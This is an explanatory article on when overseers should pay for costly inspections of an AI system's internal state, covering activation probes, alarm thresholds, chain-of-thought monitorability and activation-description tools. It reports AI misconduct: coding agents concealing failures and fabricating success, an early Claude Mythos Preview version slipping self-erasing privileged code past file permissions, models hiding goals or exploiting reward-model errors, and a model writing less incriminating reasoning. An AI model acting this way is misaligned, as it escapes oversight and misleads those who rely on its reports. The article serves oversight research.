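# When to pay for an inspection of an AI system's internal state

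## What is an inspection of an AI system's internal state, and what does it cost?

An inspection of an AI system's internal state is a close check for a condition that the system's output does not show. For example, a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) may have met an error and left it out of its report. Every task also has signs of such conditions that take fewer resources to check: scores computed from the model's internals, the reasoning it writes out, and its own account of its work. These signs are imperfect, so somebody has to decide which cases to inspect. An inspection uses computing, time and people, but skipping it may let a concealed failure through.

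The overseer is the person, team or monitoring system that decides whether to pay for an inspection and can let the AI system continue or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight" only for people who monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it, with software in a supporting role. But in many monitoring systems, software makes the first decision and a person sees only the cases it passes on, so "overseer" here has to cover both people and software.

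### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long. These numbers, called activations, encode much of what the model has computed about the text so far, including things that never appear in its answer.

A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score for one particular state. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version. The developer collects texts with known labels, runs them through the model, stores the activations from a middle layer, and fits a list of weights w that separates the two labels. For a new text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the probe computes

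score = σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b )

where b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

The meaning of the score depends on the training examples. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) wanted a probe that detects an agent's belief that an action is unauthorised, rather than one that only recognises risky-looking actions. They therefore built pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, such as a line in a policy or the status of a ticket, so that the same action is permitted in one version and forbidden in the other. Recognising the action is then not enough to tell the versions apart. They apply the probe after the agent has written its reasoning and before it calls a tool, so an alarm can still stop the action.

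### The states that overseers look for

The most common case is a failure that the agent doesn't mention. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real programming sessions for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work in 37% of them. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), 26% of failed coding runs contained fabricated success, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the step after which the run could no longer recover.

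Those figures come from reports and logs, which don't show whether the failure had registered anywhere inside the model. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and gave the chains to small language models. A probe of the models' activations separated corrupted from clean chains almost perfectly, while the models' stated confidence did not distinguish them. Yet the same probe did hardly better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. A probe that detects an error in the activations may therefore be of little use for predicting whether the task will fail. The two can coincide, however. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), activations at the first reasoning step already gave some warning that the whole attempt would fail.

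A hidden objective is harder to find from the outside. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one was trained to have that goal, so only its denial is false. The visible text has the same structure in both cases, and an overseer can't tell which model has the goal by reading it.

An agent's belief that an action is unauthorised matters because the agent may act anyway and then hide what it did. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document covering the model's tests and risks, describes a case involving an early version of the model. The agent lacked permission to edit certain files, so it inserted code that would run with higher privileges into a configuration file and made the code disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a plausible technical reason for the clean-up.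 While the agent ran the clean-up commands, internal features associated with strategic manipulation were active.

Terms like "belief" need a working definition before anyone can measure them. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if the text in front of it contains clear evidence for the statement, if the model asserts the statement once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if it could have done well in training only by internalising the statement. A knowing falsehood is then an assertion that the model believes, in this sense, to be false. This definition is enough for an overseer's purposes, though it doesn't cover intent or experience.

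### State, indicator and inspection

The internal state is the fact about the AI system that the overseer wants to know. An indicator is an imperfect sign of it that takes few resources to obtain and is available for every case. An inspection is a closer look that takes extra resources, and the overseer does it only for some cases. Confusing these three things leads to errors such as treating a high probe score as the concealed failure itself.

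Anthropic's monitoring of training runs has all three. The states of interest included deception and unsafe behaviour. The indicator was how strongly selected internal features activated in each transcript. Software recorded this and flagged the transcript if the peak reached the top 1% of a reference set. A language model then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which a feature had activated for a harmless reason, such as the model reading a text about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

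A fuller inspection is more like an investigation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to admit it. An investigating agent questions a model, in some set-ups with tools that write part of the model's reply for it or alter its activations. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submits ten guesses at the model's hidden behaviour, all of which may be wrong.

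The same tool can be an inspection or an indicator, depending on which prompts it runs on. In the system of Kramár and colleagues, a language model that reads the user's prompt is the inspection because it runs only when the probe's score is inconclusive. If it ran on every prompt, it would be an expensive indicator.

### What an inspection costs

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists four costs of a monitor: delay, memory, the burden of review, and the loss an intervention causes. It is better to count all computing, not just memory.

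A probe adds almost nothing to the computing bill, because the model has already produced the activations. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model classifier. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, give a figure of about a millionth, and Fayyazi and colleagues give a billionth of the cost of a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Each group used a different monitor for comparison, so the figures can be expected to differ. Inspection by a language model costs far more, and a monitor as capable as the system it watches could double the bill if it read everything. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this cost helps explain why powerful monitors were not already watching the agents behind this year's incidents, though they say they cannot be sure.

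Delay matters most when the inspection is supposed to prevent something, because the agent must then wait for the result. Finding a problem late also takes time. Yang and colleagues studied cases in which a user challenged a false or unsupported claim and the agent conceded the point. On average, another 4.3 user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity followed. The recorded time excludes the gap between an agent's output and the user's next message, so the time the user spent reading and thinking is additional.

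Expert time is the least measured cost. In a worked example, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) assumes that it costs $0.42 for a senior employee to look at a draft that turns out to be correct, and $50 when an error reaches the customer. These figures are illustrative, and $0.42 covers only a glance at a short text. A specialist who reads a long agent transcript alongside the model's activations would cost more.

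Inspection can also disrupt legitimate work through false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the harm depends on what the alarm triggers. It is small if the alarm only sends the case to further analysis, but large if it blocks a user directly. When Fayyazi and colleagues altered their agents' activations on every turn to steer them away from violations, two of the models also completed less permitted work. Intervening only after an alarm, and sending repeated alarms to an approver, preserved that work. False alarms are an especially serious problem in computer security, because attackers' requests closely resemble defenders' requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave the greatest weight to false alarms on harmless traffic when they set their thresholds.

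### How to describe the accuracy of a check

Here the internal state has two possible values, sound and faulty. A check's sensitivity s is the share of faulty cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of sound cases it flags. Raising a probe's threshold never increases either rate and may lower both, so it is hard to judge a check by one rate alone.

Researchers often summarise how well a score performs across all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Gao objects to relying on it because an operator has to pick one threshold, and a score that ranks cases well overall may still catch few faulty ones at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

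The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a case. Suppose a monitor checks a sound task at ten independent points, with a 5% false-alarm rate at each. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company pays for interrupted tasks, so it needs to know the rate per task.

The likelihood ratio says how much an observation should move the overseer. It is the probability of the observation if the system is faulty, divided by its probability if the system is sound:

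- for an alarm, s / f
- for silence, (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Let p be the overseer's belief, meaning the current probability that the system is faulty. The odds are p / (1 − p). Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

The coding agents in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) provide a real example, with "the step failed" in place of "the system is faulty". Of all steps, 65% failed, so the prior odds of failure are 65 to 35, or 1.86. The agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52% of failed steps and 73% of passed ones, so the likelihood ratio of such a report is 0.52 / 0.73, or about 0.71. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1.32, or a probability of 57%, which matches the failure rate measured directly among steps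 with such reports. The report therefore lowered the probability of failure by only eight percentage points.

### An invented example: the coding agent

In this invented example, a company runs a coding agent on 10,000 tasks. The agent is faulty on 1% of them, meaning it has registered a failed step and will conceal it, and sound on the other 99%. An indicator runs on every task and flags 60% of faulty tasks and 2% of sound ones. The expected result is 60 flags among the 100 faulty tasks and 198 among the 9,900 sound ones.

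| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

Before looking at the indicator, the overseer's belief is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.02 = 30, which raises the odds to 30 to 99 and the belief to about 23%, matching the 60 out of 258 in the table. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.98, about 0.41, which lowers the belief to about 0.4%, or 40 out of 9,742.

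Roughly three alarms in four are false, even though the indicator is thirty times as likely to flag a faulty task as a sound one. There are 99 sound tasks for every faulty one, so flagging 2% of the sound tasks produces more alarms than flagging 60% of the faulty ones. For an alarm to be right more often than wrong, its likelihood ratio would have to exceed 99, which at 60% sensitivity requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% or less.

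The other way to get there with this indicator is a base rate above about 3.2%. If faulty tasks were as common as the misleading reports that Yang and colleagues counted (37%), an alarm would raise the probability that a task was faulty to about 95%. Silence would be far less reassuring, because the probability would still be nearly 20%. The comparison shows only how strongly the result depends on the base rate. The 37% is not an estimate of the company's 1% base rate, because a report can contain an unsupported claim without any failure having registered inside the agent.

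At 1%, the indicator flags 258 tasks for the company's overseer. Stopping the agent on all of them would catch 60 concealed failures but lose 198 sound pieces of work. Another 40 concealed failures would still go through because the indicator did not flag them.

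## How much do cheap indicators reveal?

The indicator in the coding-agent example flags 60% of faulty tasks and 2% of sound ones. Those rates are invented. Published tests of probes often report only an AUROC, which isn't enough to work out either rate.

### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

Suppose 8% of sound cases score higher than every faulty case, and the other 92% score lower than every faulty case. A random faulty case then outscores a random sound one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. To keep false alarms to 5%, an overseer must set the threshold among the scores of that top 8%, above every faulty case, and so detects no faults. This example is extreme, but if the scores of sound and faulty cases followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 would still mean only about 63% detection at the same false-alarm rate.

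The AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of a faulty case with a sound one. But at a low false-alarm rate, the share of faults caught depends only on how the faulty cases compare with the few highest-scoring sound ones. For a coding agent, those sound cases might be tasks in which a step failed and the agent then repaired it. Even if such tasks are too rare to affect the AUROC much, they determine how high the threshold must be.

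### How many sound cases a threshold needs

The overseer has to choose the threshold before seeing the cases it will apply to. One way to do this is to score a set of cases already known to be sound and use the highest score as the threshold. The set must be large enough that its highest score is unlikely to be misleadingly low.

Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it through bad luck. Take the score that a share α of all sound cases exceed. The threshold ends up too low only if every case in the set scores below that level. For one case the probability is 1 − α, and for m independent cases it is (1 − α)^m. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

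m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, the result is 58.4, so the overseer needs at least 59 sound cases. If δ stays at 5%, a 10% limit requires 29 cases, and the 2% limit in the coding-agent example requires 149. The alarms in that example would be right more often than wrong at a limit of 0.6%, which takes 498 cases to certify.

Gao applies this rule to activation monitors and notes that it does not guarantee that they will detect faults. A threshold based on 59 cases is also usually stricter than it needs to be. A new sound case exceeds the highest of 59 earlier ones only one time in 60, so the overseer can be more certain of keeping false alarms within the limit but will miss more faults. A larger set allows a lower threshold. With 372 sound cases, the twelfth-highest score is enough for a 5% limit. The cases must be independent and resemble those the monitor will check later,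 so 59 steps from one long task would not qualify.

### How false alarms accumulate within a task

The earlier calculation for ten checks is one case of a general rule. A sound task gets through n independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate f, with probability (1 − f)^n, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^n

At f = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 23% with five independent checks, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Real checks of the same task are rarely independent. The rate per task can range from f, if the false alarms always coincide, to n × f (up to 100%), if they never do. The rate per check is therefore not enough to determine the rate per task, and as Gao points out, testing more individual checks doesn't help.

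The 2% in the coding-agent example is the false-alarm rate per task. If each task instead went through ten independent checks, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, about 18% of sound tasks would be flagged at least once, or about 1,811 tasks instead of 198. Even if the ten checks together caught all 100 faulty tasks, only about one flagged task in nineteen would be faulty. To keep the rate at 2% per task, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

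### Gao's audit of four alarms

Gao tested how much of a good AUROC survives when the thresholds are fixed in advance. The audit compares monitors that use only visible information, probes of activations, and joint monitors that combine the two. Each threshold had to keep false alarms below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, judged on sound cases separate from the test. Detection of at least 80% was the target. There were four settings:

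- **High-stakes requests:** whether a user's request is high-stakes, using the data of McKenzie and colleagues.
- **Refusals:** whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, predicted before it writes anything.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Each case consists of ten attempts at the same task, and one alarm on a safe attempt is enough to count as a false alarm.
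- **ST-WebAgentBench:** whether an agent working in customer-management software will fail its task.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detected (5% limit) | False alarms (5% limit) | Detected (10% limit) | False alarms (10% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, joint | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.80 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
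| AgentDojo, joint | 0.80 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.92 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.87 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

In the first two settings, the joint monitors had excellent AUROCs but missed 36% and 28% of positive cases at the 5% false-alarm limit. On high-stakes requests, a cautious threshold explains part of the shortfall. Only 69 sound cases were available for setting the threshold, so it had to equal their highest score, and the actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%. Caution explains little of the shortfall on refusals, where a nominal 5% threshold without the 95% guarantee would have raised the activation probe's detection rate only from 72% to 75%.

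The activations were still useful. At the 5% limit, monitors that used only visible information detected 38% of high-stakes requests and 61% of refusals, well below the joint monitors' rates.

The mismatch was worst on AgentDojo, where the monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases. Gao also labels the evidence insufficient, having set a minimum of 40 positive cases beforehand. With no detections in 38 cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 9%, but even then the monitor would be a poor alarm.

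With false alarms limited to 10%, the other AgentDojo monitors still gave them on 18.7% to 20% of cases. Their thresholds came from 100 sound cases, far more than the minimum of 29. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as those 100, the activation probe would have had less than a 0.2% chance of giving so many false alarms. The test used different user tasks from those used to set the thresholds, as will happen with most monitors in use, and more cases like the original 100 would not have solved the problem.

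ST-WebAgentBench supplied only 23 independent sound cases for setting a threshold. That is too few even for the 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

One remedy is to train the probe for the range of thresholds that the overseer will use. When Gao did this for refusals, detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms, although the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But the test results were already known by then, and a version for the 5% limit lowered detection from 72% to 57%. The audit also doesn't estimate how often probes fail in general, because the four settings are not a random sample, and the AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests both used a single layer of one model with seven billion parameters.

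### What activations can add to the visible text

It may seem obvious that activations contain information that the text doesn't. For a reader with unlimited ability, this is false whenever the text includes everything the model worked from. Let O be everything the overseer can see, Y the property the overseer wants to know, and A the activations. If the model computes A from O alone, then A = g(O) for some fixed function g. Any rule h that the overseer applies to the activations is then also a rule applied to the text, namely h(g(O)). In the notation of information theory,

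I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. Gao calls this result the information ceiling. In practical terms, someone with the full text and a copy of the model could recompute the activations.

Activations can be valuable to real monitors because those monitors have limited ability. Similarly, the product of two large numbers adds no information to the numbers themselves, but having it saves people the work of multiplying. Activations helped in this way on high-stakes requests and refusals. They didn't help on AgentDojo, where adding them to the visible information lost one detection at the 5% limit and changed none at the 10% limit.

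Two other experiments suggest that much of what monitors get from activations is available elsewhere. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compares monitors that use the activations behind a given piece of behaviour with monitors that use other runs of the same model with similar visible properties. The monitors using other runs recovered most of the performance. The original activations gave a modest, consistent gain, which could be larger on inputs where rewording changes what the model does.

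*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines methods that use a language model to describe activations in words. In its experiments, a second model received only the input text as reconstructed from the activations, and it did as well as the original method on half of the tasks. A fluent description of a model's activations may therefore largely describe what the model has read.

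The ceiling no longer applies when the overseer can't see part of the input. Call the hidden part H. It might be an operator's instructions, a retrieved document or an error message missing from the log. The activations now depend on both O and H, and they can add information up to the amount that H itself would provide:

I(Y; A | O) ≤ I(Y; H | O)

If a coding agent reads an error message that isn't recorded in the overseer's log, a probe may reveal something that even a perfect reader of the log would miss. Recording the message would remove this advantage and may be the better solution.

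Training can be hidden in the same way. For a single known model, the weights (the numbers fixed by training) are part of the function g, so the ceiling holds. But Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that produce similar text denying a goal that only one of them has. An overseer who doesn't know which model is running lacks a fact that affects the activations. A probe could in principle supply that fact if it was trained to detect the right distinction.

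### When the inputs change

Google's experience with Gemini shows how much a probe's error rates can depend on the kind of input. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and set the thresholds using separate prompts. They then tested the probes on longer prompts and on conversations that became malicious over several turns. The longest prompts were about a million tokens, mostly ordinary code surrounding a short request.

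| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting ("attention") | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Learned weighting, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
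| Highest-scoring tokens only | 10% | 0% | 21% | 82% |

A standard attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% of attacks in long ones. The probe averages across the prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can dilute a short malicious passage. Training on long prompts corrected this but made training 22 times as expensive. A probe trained only on short prompts did nearly as well when it used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

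A low miss rate can be misleading. The probe in the last row of the table caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Prompt length is probably part of the reason, because each additional token is another chance for something harmless to score highly.

Solving the length problem left other weaknesses. The ten-token design, which Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments, still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten. No design was best on every kind of input. Even copies of the same design performed differently depending on the random values their training started from, so the group trained 100 copies of each design and kept the one that did best on the validation prompts. An overseer who knows only a probe's average detection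 rate can't tell how it will do on the next long conversation.

### When the model changes

A probe can also fail because its model has changed. Developers often compress a model or train it further for a particular purpose, which may shift the activation directions the probe relies on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models and retested the unchanged probes after twelve kinds of model update.

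Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with less precision, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of the combinations tested. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of them, depending on the method. In about 14% of the fine-tuned combinations, the AUROC fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable. Across all updates, large drops were far more common in probes for personal information (57% of combinations) than in probes for refusals (8%).

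Here too, the change in AUROC understates how much worse the probe gets. For the probe that detects high-stakes situations, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median drop in detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was about 12 percentage points. An overseer who checked only the AUROC after an update might conclude that the probe still worked about as well as before.

The information usually survives the update. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Another repair needs no labels. The overseer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the original probe works again. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 combinations that needed it, but the standard was lenient. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the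 lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. Before using such a probe as an alarm, the overseer would still have to certify its threshold on sound cases from the updated model. It is also not yet known whether the results hold for models much larger than the two in the experiment.

### Visible reasoning as a second indicator

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another language model can read it for signs of trouble. Unlike activations, the chain of thought isn't fully determined by the prompt, because its words are sampled partly at random. It can therefore contain information about a particular run that even a perfect reader of the prompt would lack.

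Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a limit on what this information is worth. Compare an ideal monitor that reads both prompt and reasoning with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy is at most

√(2 × I(property; reasoning | prompt))

with information measured in natural units (nats). If the reasoning provides 0.02 nats about the property, for example, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points. The information has to concern the property itself. An agent's reasoning may explain its code in detail, and so say a good deal about the answer, without mentioning that a test failed.

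A practical monitor falls short of the ideal for two reasons. It may infer the wrong next action from the model's reasoning, or it may infer the right action but misjudge whether it counts as misconduct. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the larger problem with current models. A more capable monitor can reduce it, but no monitor can recover information that the reasoning leaves out.

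Researchers have several ways to measure "monitorability", which is how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both in October 2025, in tests that gave them no reason to hide anything. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses evaluations in which a separate monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer. In some of these evaluations, the monitor predicts a property of the answer, and the score is the geometric mean of sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f), or √(s × (1 − f)).

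That last score has the same weakness as the AUROC. The coding agent's indicator, with 60% sensitivity and 2% false alarms, would score 0.77, and a monitor with 77% sensitivity and 23% false alarms would score the same. But at a base rate of 1%, an alarm from the first raises the overseer's belief to 23%, while one from the second raises it to only 3%.

The favourable results of 2025 may not carry over to newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths.

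OpenAI had little commercial reason to announce this, which makes the direction of the change credible. It is less clear how much the change matters in ordinary use. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

The cause is also uncertain. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) discusses two explanations. More capable models may need to write out fewer steps. Alternatively, Astra may pass each token through the same layers several times, which would let it do more work without writing anything down, but this design is only speculation. In small open models built this way, extra passes made the reasoning less revealing on three of eight tasks when the prompt asked for concealment.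 On logic problems, the smaller model's monitorability score fell from 78% to 42%. However, looped models were not consistently less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

When an agent's visible reasoning reveals less, the main effect for an overseer is that the absence of an alarm becomes less reassuring. Suppose the coding agent's indicator were a monitor of its visible reasoning, and a new version of the agent cut the monitor's sensitivity from 60% to 30% while the false alarm rate stayed at 2%. Among 10,000 tasks, the monitor would then miss 70 concealed failures instead of 40. Total alarms would fall from 258 to 228, and the overseer could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the agent.

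Using a probe and visible reasoning together may help, but only to the extent that their errors differ. In the coding-agent example, an alarm from the probe puts the odds of a fault at 30 to 99, a probability of 23%. Suppose a reasoning monitor also raises an alarm, with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the two err independently among sound tasks and among faulty ones, the odds become 150 to 99 and the probability rises to 60%. If the reasoning monitor always raises an alarm when the probe does, the probability stays at 23%.

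Gao's results include examples close to both extremes. At the 5% limit, adding the visible input to the activation probe raised detection of high-stakes requests from 50% to 64%, but left detection of refusals at 72%. An overseer therefore has to test two indicators together on the same labelled cases before multiplying their likelihood ratios.

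## How accurate is the expensive inspection itself?

An alarm from the coding agent's indicator raises the overseer's estimate of the chance that the task is unsound to only 23%. A closer inspection could determine whether it is, but that inspection has its own sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Researchers can measure those rates only when they know whether a model has a fault, so most of the evidence comes from models in which somebody planted a fault for others to find.

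### Splitting activations into features

Language models seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap and each number plays a part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It learns a long dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

in which almost all the weights are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Each direction is a "feature", like those that Anthropic tracked in its training runs.

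Features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active, proposes a label, and checks how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress the known weakness that a label can pass this check because it describes something that merely tends to accompany the feature. For example, a feature labelled "concealed failure" might respond to any discussion of errors.

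### Describing activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the suspect model on a prompt and record its activations. They then give the oracle a question preceded by placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

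h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learns to use this input by training on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the other model's instructions. Training took 90 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model. After that, an inspection needs only a question and the recorded activations.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the target model together. The first turns an activation h into a short English description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ the average one, the quality of the reconstruction is

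1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers keep the descriptions in English by first training both copies on ordinary text summaries and then penalising the first copy for drifting from that style.

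### Whether the descriptions are true

NLAs make many false claims about the text that the target model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. An overseer can check claims about the text against the text itself, but has no equivalent check for claims about what the model was planning.

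*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a scoring model can recognise the true account of an activation. Across 40 conversations, the model ranked the true account above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the true account above fluent versions with one, two or four of the claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Šekrst and Geld explain that this is to be expected because the second copy only needs enough information to identify the activation, and a description can provide that while misstating what the activation does.

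According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an activation oracle can score well just by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests in which the text alone should not be enough. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Its activations therefore contained information that it didn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with a strong model to read the text may need the descriptions less.

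Another of their tests resembles the coding-agent example. The researchers give Qwen a clerical task that it can't complete because a tool is broken, and keep the cases in which it invents a result without saying so. A judge looks in the NLA's descriptions for signs that Qwen internally represented the result as invented. Some descriptions contain phrases such as "mock license records". However, the results varied so much between NLAs trained from different random starting points that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare designs. The test also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every case included an invented result.

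Describing every token of a long transcript costs too much, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped with fabrication, because signs of it ran through the whole invented passage, but it stopped helping once the stretch was longer than the passage. Averaging hurt when the model was keeping a secret word, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the reply. An overseer who wants to save money this way needs to know roughly how much of the text would show signs of the fault.

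### Testing a suspected cause

Features and descriptions suggest an explanation. A steering experiment tests it by changing the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. Šekrst and Geld use an Anthropic experiment from 2025 as their standard. Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

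An NLA makes such experiments easier to set up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

In another experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model to match made it give odd numbers much more often. The researchers conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but object to calling it a belief, because a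 representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, would respond to the same steering. An overseer who only wants to know whether the reward affected the answer doesn't need to decide whether the state is a belief.

### Finding a hidden objective

In the best-known full investigation with a planted fault, in 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals, failed, according to FAR.AI's Deception Team in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026).

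Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that earlier successes at this task depended heavily on access to the training data, so this result may not show what internal access is worth. They repeated the investigation with a variant of the model and used a language-model agent as the auditor. The variant had been trained on invented research documents describing 52 biases of reward models, and then trained further to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the variant had learned that these habits were documented errors of reward models.

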